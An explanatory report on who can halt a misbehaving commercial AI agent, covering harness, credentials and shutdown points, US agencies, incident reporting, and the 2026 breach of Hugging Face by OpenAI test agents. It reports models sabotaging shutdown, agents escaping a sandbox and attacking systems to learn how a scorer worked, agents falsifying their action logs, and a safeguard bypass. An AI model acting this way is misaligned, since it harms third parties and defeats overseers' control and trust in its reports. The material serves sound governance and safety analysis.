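# Who decides whether a commercially built AI agent keeps running: firms, civilian agencies and the military chain of command

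## What it means to control a running AI agent

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If a delivery is late, an agent can look up the shipment, write to the carrier and book another truck, whereas a chatbot would just answer questions about the delay. Private firms, most of them American, build the most capable agents, and businesses, civilian agencies, armed forces and intelligence services run them. When an agent acts outside its instructions, more than one of these parties may claim the right to decide whether it keeps running.

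Control needs a testable definition, and *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defense systems in Eurasia Review, offers a workable one. Under its definition, accountable people control a system if they can prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside its authorised scope, within the time that the mission allows. This test depends on timing and not on what the system "intends". If an order to cancel takes effect only after an irreversible action, control has failed, even if the cancellation itself went smoothly.

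### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. But a language model on its own only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machinery, illustrates this with an email. A model asked to send one outputs a request, and no email is sent until a program with access to the account carries out the request.

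That program is the harness. *SIA* (2026), a technical paper on agents that improve themselves, makes the same distinction between weights and harness. The harness consists of all the fixed code and text: the standing instructions that precede every request to the model, the code that passes the model's requests to tools such as file storage, and the code that turns the model's responses into usable answers.

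The weights and the harness usually run on different computers. The harness may run on a rented server while the weights are on another firm's specialised processors, which use the same weights to handle requests from many other customers.

An agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into accounts and services. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to catalogue them before anything goes wrong. His list includes keys for calling other services, accounts set up for software instead of people, and tokens that let one program act with another's permissions.

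Lending matters because an agent can delegate. It may hand part of its task to a second agent (a sub-agent), schedule an action for later, or launch a program that runs independently. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that all of these can persist after the agent that started them stops. Stopping the agent can even trigger new activity if a program is set to begin a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent.

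### Where someone can stop it

Telling an AI agent to stop is not a reliable way to stop it. Perez reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into their standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank anything a user types. The situations were contrived and the models date from 2025. On a different benchmark, built from realistic and benign scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Agents can also obey too easily. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

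A reliable way to stop an agent therefore has to work no matter what the model writes. The harness is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the same point from the buyer's perspective: an instruction to stop does little good while the agent can still use its tools.

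Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. Each of them leaves something going.

| Where | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Ends new output | Tools may still carry out instructions already issued | The firm that provides the model |
| Connections to tools and services | Cuts off a tool | The harness may retry, or take another route | The organisation using the agent |
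| The harness's server | Ends the harness there | Someone can start it again elsewhere | The organisation using the agent, or a cloud company |
| The model's servers | Ends the model's answers to requests | The harness keeps running, with requests to tools already under way | The firm that provides the model |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
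| The power supply | Shuts down the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may not survive | Utility or data centre |

He does not claim the list is complete. For example, when agents work as a group, it is also possible to intervene in the channel through which they exchange messages. Stopping an agent by any method on the list does not recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a record in somebody else's database.

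According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, incident responders at a US government workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that reaches many connected services. They wanted procedures based on the agent's permissions instead, which in practice means finding its credentials and revoking them on every service that accepts them.

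### Developer, host and operator

An organisation's access to each part of an agent depends on its role. The developer trained the model, the host runs the computers, and the operator gives the agent its tasks. One organisation may fill all three roles.

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to rebook delayed shipments. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it is also the model's host. A cloud company hosts the harness. The freight company is the operator, and it has given the agent a login to its booking system. One night the agent starts cancelling bookings that nobody asked it to change.

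If the developer closes the freight company's account, the agent loses access to the developer's model. Cancellations the harness has already sent will still go through, and the agent will keep running if the freight company set up the harness to switch to another firm's model. The cloud company can shut down its server, which stops the harness but not a sub-agent running elsewhere. The freight company can revoke the agent's login to the booking system. This immediately stops cancellations there, but the agent can still email the carriers and ask them to cancel. All three have to act to be sure the agent stops completely, and doing so does not restore the shipments already cancelled.

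Had the freight company downloaded an openly published model and run it on its own machines, the developer would have no switch at all.

### Ability, right and duty

The ability to stop an agent depends on having access to the password, the server or the weights. The law determines who has the right to order a stop, and an official may have that right without any access. A duty to stop an agent is a legal or contractual obligation to use the ability to stop it when certain conditions arise.

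Perez describes an accident in which the ability, the right and the duty to stop a machine did not coincide. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button and had the right to, but bystanders generally have no duty to rescue under American law, and none of them pressed it. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

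The mismatches are different with AI agents. The stranger with the borrowed display name was able to shut down an agent but had no right to do so. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, an operator will have to suspend its use of such a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Yet the operator usually cannot inspect the model, and it has no access to the parts that other firms run. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure but, as Perez observes, does not settle who may order someone to use it.

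Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of case. Clear legal authority was mostly missing in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, while technical capacity was mostly missing in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems. These proportions are rough because language models did the classifying and the reported incidents are not a random sample. If the pattern holds, an official given new power to stop agents would often lack the technical means to do so.

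### Command, regulation and contract

The right to stop an agent can come from owning the machine, but also from command, regulation or contract, which work very differently.

Command is the authority that a military superior has over subordinates by law and position. In the phrase "command and control", control means what makes that authority effective, namely the communications that carry orders down and the reports from which the commander learns whether they were carried out. The chain of command is the line along which orders travel. For American military operations, it runs from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the heads of the major commands, and down to the officer at the scene. A subordinate must obey a lawful order even if no one explains it, and refusal is a crime.

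Regulation applies to people outside the chain of command. A civilian agency acts under a power the legislature gave it, normally has to state its reasons, and can lose in court. A contract binds only the parties to it, and only to its terms. A firm that breaks a contract risks having to pay damages and losing the customer.

Suppose an army depot uses the freight agent. The colonel in charge has command, so she can order a sergeant to revoke the agent's login. She cannot give orders to the developer's engineers, who are civilians at a private firm. If she wants them to close the account, the depot needs a contract term that allows this and an official with authority to invoke it. A regulator with the necessary statutory power could order the developer to close that account, or every account. The agent is equipment and has no place in the chain of command, so the orders go to the people who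 have its credentials. If none of the colonel's subordinates have them, she has very little control over the agent despite her command.

### Three settings

Who is able to stop an agent, and who is allowed to, depends on where it is running. Most of the disputed cases fall into three settings.

Setting A is an agent inside a developer's own tests. The developer normally has the weights, the harness, the test machines and the credentials, so it has nearly all the ability to control the agent and, as owner, presumably the right. Lu, a researcher at Australia's science agency CSIRO, explains that testers may switch off safeguards on purpose and let an agent misbehave inside a sealed environment to see what it does next. They should stop it when it could affect real systems or people, when it exceeds the agreed limits, or when they can no longer monitor it properly.

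When outside evaluators run similar tests, they are the ones able to stop the agent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found agents taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review, the institute itself ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. Once an agent gets out, the owner of the system it has reached may be the only one able to act. That same month, for example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, halted an intrusion without knowing that it came from OpenAI's test agents.

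Setting B is a commercial agent that civilian customers use. The ability to stop it is divided as in the freight example, and each firm has the right to stop its own part, subject to its contracts. The government's right to stop the agent is much less clear. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national-security authorities, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The department claimed the right to cut off access, but Anthropic had the ability to do it. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. The directive remains unpublished, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated.

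In Setting C, the agent runs on military or intelligence networks. The ability to control it presumably lies with whoever runs the network and the copy of the model on it, which could be a military unit, an intelligence agency or a contractor. The developer may have no connection to that copy, an issue that became public in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The right to control the agent presumably follows the chain of command (or, in a civilian intelligence agency, runs up to its director), with the firm holding any rights the contract reserves to it.

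A US-led political declaration on military AI, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023, commits governments to safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It does not name the officer with the right to decide when to do so. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which an operator has the right to stop a whole operation but can stop only part of it. The operator suspends a logistics agent's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order, but a sub-agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

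### The US bodies involved

Seven American bodies have some part in these decisions:

- The Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, runs the armed forces and buys their AI systems.
- Cyber Command is the military command that defends the department's networks and conducts operations in cyberspace.
- The National Security Agency gathers foreign signals intelligence; the NSA describes itself as both a combat support agency of the department and a member of the intelligence community.
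- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure companies defend their systems.
- The FBI, in the Justice Department, investigates computer crime and foreign espionage inside the country.
- The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models and helps to write voluntary guidance.
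- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president.

NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten practices for AI incidents in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these practices are voluntary, so they don't give any of the three the power to order that an agent be stopped. It is also not settled which body would take the lead. Executive Order 14,409, issued in June 2026, assigns AI security tasks to five officials, who are to work partly through CISA and the NSA, but puts none of them in charge. By Perez's account, none of the five was involved when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models a week after the order.

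## Noticing an incident and telling the government

None of these bodies can decide what to do about a misbehaving agent until someone notices the problem and tells them. In the best-documented case of 2026, the developer had warning signs on its servers for weeks, and the victim disclosed the incident publicly before the developer realised its agents were responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

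In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran both as agents in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This was Setting A, with OpenAI as developer, host and operator.

The agents shared one internal server that let them fetch software packages. They used it first to post messages to each other and then to get out. The dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August, except for the complaint to law enforcement, which is reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

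| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the internal network. Responders trace it to a cyber evaluation and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
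| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have administrator-level control of the server. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume, with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an autonomous agent of unknown origin and has reported it to law enforcement. |
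| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably the attackers. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

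On 27 June, the staff on call decided that the agents could keep running. They knew that agents were passing messages and using the server to move through the network. More than a week later, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

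METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

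METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, so METR's work cannot be used to check OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided on 27 June.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind them.

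There is little evidence of contact with the government. Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder to law enforcement. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog (which makes the server software), but no government agency. OpenAI may have told one privately. If it did not, the authorities learned the attacker's identity from a company announcement, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

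### How long notice took

OpenAI was much slower to give notice in another case. Its agents got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, puts the gap between breach and notice at 84 days. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute isolated its machines within an hour of detecting trouble in its 122 test runs in July 2026.

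| Case | Interval | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert of 27 June to linking its agents to the attack | 23 days |
| Hugging Face | Break-in to linking its agents to the attack | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | Making the link to telling Hugging Face | Same day |
| Medicare portal | Access to OpenAI's discovery | June to August |
| Medicare portal | Access to notice to the Australian government | 84 days |
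| UK institute | Detection to isolating the machines | Under an hour |

The hour and the 84 days measure different things. The institute's hour runs from detection to isolating the machines, so it excludes the time the agents had already been active and any time needed to tell anyone. The institute also had an easier job because it was running the tests itself and, as a government body, did not have to work out which part of the state to call before acting.

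In both OpenAI cases, a good part of the delay came before the company knew what its agents had done. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part, but it could have shortened the wait between August and September in the Medicare case.

Other developers have been slow too. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Victims who are told late can also lose evidence. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim told 84 days after an incident has six days left to save the logs from it.

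OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover models' written reasoning as well as their actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but METR did not check that claim.

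### What counts as a control incident

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices on 16 October, three months after the attack. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which developers test models. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

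NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and an event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

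By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident when its agents took administrator control of the package server, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May might have been a near-miss. If the guidance had existed then, OpenAI would have had something to share with the government before any agent entered Hugging Face's production systems.

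"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, or by a backdoor that somebody built into the model. The agencies compare control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face attack was, but a control incident may also be an unauthorised payment or movement of a machine.

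The definition is hard to apply because it depends on the cause, which people often learn last. If the freight agent starts cancelling bookings at night because a forged email from a carrier contained hidden instructions to cancel, an attacker instructed the agent, and the exclusion applies. If the agent starts cancelling without any such instruction, it is a control incident. The freight company sees the same cancellations either way and has to act before it knows the cause.

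TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion a blind spot. There is a case for excluding hostile attacks, since security teams already have procedures for them and the new guidance is meant to fill a different gap. The exclusion does little damage if staff report incidents first and classify them later, but more if they wait to establish the cause before telling anyone.

### Preparing for an incident and detecting it

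The agencies advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. An agent should have only the access its task requires. It should run on single-use infrastructure where possible, and reach the network through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. Agents should communicate only through channels intended for it. OpenAI's package server did not meet this standard, because many agents shared a login and could see traces of one another's activity.

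Operators should also decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Written criteria might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when on-call staff had to judge whether agents moving through the internal network justified stopping a test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want training runs, evaluations and deployments to start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

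The National Law Review lists four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. Operators should keep monitors and logs out of the agents' reach and plant "canaries", decoys that set off an alarm when an agent outside its permitted area touches them. They should also attack their own monitors to find weak points, assuming that a model's output may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor reading it. The falsified transcripts that METR found are a good reason for this precaution.

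TechRadar's contributor objects that the four layers omit identity, meaning the credentials an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The service that receives the agent's requests keeps its own log of them, which the agent does not write. The Hugging Face case supports him, because OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations by matching stolen credentials, a server name and an outside account that appeared in both.

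### Who has to be told

Federal law requires little of this reporting from private AI developers in the United States. The October guidance adds voluntary notice but does not change existing legal duties.

| Recipient | What it receives | Is it compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Cybersecurity incidents | For federal civilian agencies, yes; for most others, not yet |
| Law enforcement | Intrusions and other suspected crimes | Only where a specific law requires it |
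| The Commerce centre (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of what the agent did | No |
| Affected parties | Notice, timelines and transcripts | Not under the guidance; a contract or another law may require notice |
| The public | Details, as early as feasible | Only where a specific law requires it |

A wider duty to report to CISA is pending. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. CISA must issue a rule before the duty takes effect. It missed a legal deadline of October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule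 was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

Even a finished rule may miss many control incidents, because it may not cover AI developers. Congress also wrote the act mainly with the victims of attacks in mind, so a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system may have nothing to report under it, though the victim might.

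Some firms have other reporting duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would impose a 15-day reporting rule. Defense contracts commonly require contractors to report cyber incidents affecting defense information to the Department of Defense within 72 hours. As a result, the only federal body some firms must tell is a military one.

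NIST's presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, given at a NIST workshop in May 2026, distinguished formal reporting to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Notifying the Commerce centre is closer to the exchange of knowledge, because a firm chooses whether to do it and the guidance sets no penalty for not notifying it.

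Voluntary practices can still acquire legal weight. A National Law Review article predicts that courts and others will use them as a benchmark for whether a firm behaved reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. It also advises firms to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were working for its lawyers. Such arrangements are normal, but they can give a firm grounds to withhold findings from an agency that has only asked for them.

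### When an intelligence agency hears first

NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had co-issued the guidance, and the centre is to receive the same voluntary reports as the Commerce centre. A firm could report to both at once or call the NSA first, especially if it suspects a foreign attacker or the agent has touched a defense system. In Setting C the firm may not get to choose who learns first, because the military or intelligence unit that runs the agent is likely to notice the problem before anyone else.

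Telling the government could save time. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not whose it was, while OpenAI had known since 5 July that its test agents had taken over a server. An agency with both facts could have asked OpenAI whether the agent was one of its own, four days before the companies worked that out. CISA or the Commerce centre could have done this as well as the NSA. The NSA would add foreign intelligence, which could help establish whether a hostile state was involved. It could also warn military users of the same model over classified networks, without waiting for a public announcement.

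A firm can report this quickly only if it recognises that it has something to report. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the run needed to stop, so it seems unlikely that they would have called the NSA.

The drawback of reporting to an intelligence agency is that fewer people find out. The agency can classify what it learns, and most victims have nobody cleared to read it. The guidance recommends notifying affected parties and, where appropriate, the public, but a firm that has told the NSA might reasonably wait for the agency's view before telling anyone else. The NSA also has interests of its own, because software flaws that the manufacturer does not know about are valuable for gathering signals intelligence. OpenAI's agents used such flaws, and OpenAI reported the first of them to JFrog on 6 July, the day after it took the server offline. If the NSA had heard first, someone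 there might have argued for delaying that report.

Classifying the records would also weaken outside scrutiny. METR could count the agents because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts and let it publish. OpenAI still set the dates under review and could redact non-public information, and METR admits that not wanting to discourage other firms from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting. METR wants future investigations to also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. A firm could not give researchers access to classified records on its own authority. The researchers would need security clearances, and the government would decide what they could publish.

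CISA, a civilian agency, can also protect voluntary reports from disclosure, and there are good reasons to keep an unrepaired flaw secret for a while. But a civilian agency that neither runs the agent nor has a use for the flaw has less reason to prolong the secrecy. When an incident happens in a commercial test, promptly telling a civilian agency as well as the NSA would be almost as fast as telling the NSA alone and would preserve more scrutiny. The guidance permits this but can't require it.

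### The Commerce centre in late 2026

CAISSI is the obvious civilian body to receive incident reports. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) presented NIST's plans to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine. The centre's experience of testing models and their safeguards informed the October incident-response practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices do not give the centre power to demand a report or inspect a laboratory.

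The work on what an AI incident report should contain is also unfinished. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to examine reporting needs, set up a community of specialists and revise NIST's main guide to incident response. The first part of the revised guide would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. There might also be a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, where misbehaviour by an agent already in use would most naturally belong.

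## Which existing powers could stop an agent, or keep it running

An agency that hears about a misbehaving agent can only ask the firm to act unless some law lets it give orders. No federal statute gives officials a general power to shut down an AI system. Older laws cover exports, sanctions, defense supply, communications and crime, each with its own conditions and targets. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two commercial models, and both went offline for 18 days. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the dispute, this was the first time government intervention had led a firm to suspend general access to a model.

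### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

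At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

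The letter did not bar American customers from using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the government caused a worldwide suspension although it had ordered a narrower one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the rival accounts of the danger. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little, but Anthropic ran that test itself and had an interest in the result.

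The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release standards. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and to report serious bypasses promptly.

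This dispute was about users misusing a model, and no agent had acted outside its instructions. The letter would have left large gaps as a way of stopping an agent, because it restricted who could use the model. An agent working for an American customer could have kept running if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. In Setting A, where the developer is testing its own agent, a similar letter could lock out foreign engineers while the agent kept running. Rozenshtein points out that those engineers may be the people needed to fix the problem.

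### Whether export law covers a running model

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The government did not publish the June letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The letter contains the legal basis that Perez found unstated. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users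 in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used the second ground to restrict all foreign nationals worldwide.

The harder problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the firm releases the technology. A Fable user sends a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control, according to Mayer Brown.

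The department could reply that access gradually gives away what a model can do, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to it and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The department could also reply that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. But the letter covered both models in full, without singling out any kind of answer.

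Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The two analyses that worked from the letter's text are more doubtful, and they seem right. The argument for controlling the export of weights is much stronger than the argument for controlling access to a model that stays on the firm's own servers. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access. This suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

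A firm has little chance to contest such a letter before it has to obey it. The 2018 act also exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded the powers the statute gives it or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to decide.

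### Defense supply, sanctions and communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to keeping an agent running than to stopping one. It lets the president require a firm to accept an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders if he considers this necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Departments place these orders under a system the Commerce Department runs. A firm normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, depending on its priority, and wilful refusal is a crime. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, so an official would first have to check that it is in force.

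Under the regulations, a firm can reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, so much depends on what counts as its product. A developer that sells access to a model would struggle to refuse the army more of that access, but it could argue that it has never supplied a version without safeguards. The Department of Defense threatened to use the act against Anthropic in 2026, but the threat does not settle how a court would interpret the act.

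The president can also use the act to allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory he could halt an agent indirectly, by assigning a data centre's processors to other work and so depriving the agent of computing power. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal supply.

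The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, he can block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These powers could cut off a foreign customer, or an agent that a hostile state had hijacked. The act would be very hard to apply to an American firm's agent that misbehaves on an American customer's account with no foreign party involved.

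Even a foreign connection may not be enough, because the act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. In 2020 federal judges blocked orders against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service, partly because of this exemption. The Harvard essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But sanctions and export controls rest on different statutes, so the Commerce Department can't simply adopt the Treasury's interpretation.

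Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the broadest of these powers on paper. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication or let a federal department use or control it, with compensation to the owner. For radio stations, a national emergency or public disaster is enough. The section could therefore support both a shutdown and a military takeover. But Congress had telephone and telegraph lines in mind. A network provider's cables easily fit the definition, while a developer's processors fit only if a court accepts that running a model is part of transmitting messages. A commercial test of an agent that goes wrong in peacetime would not meet the requirement of a war or threat of war.

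### Orders to federal agencies

CISA can issue stop orders, but only for the federal government's civilian systems. When there is a substantial threat to a civilian agency's information security, CISA can issue an emergency directive requiring the agency to take any lawful action on an information system. In December 2020, after Russian hackers had compromised software from the firm SolarWinds, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately. If an agency received a similar order about an AI agent, it would have to revoke the agent's credentials or cut the agent's connections.

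These directives also cover a system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, although CISA addresses them to the agency. They do not cover military and intelligence systems, a developer's own tests, or a private company's agent, such as the freight company's in the earlier example.

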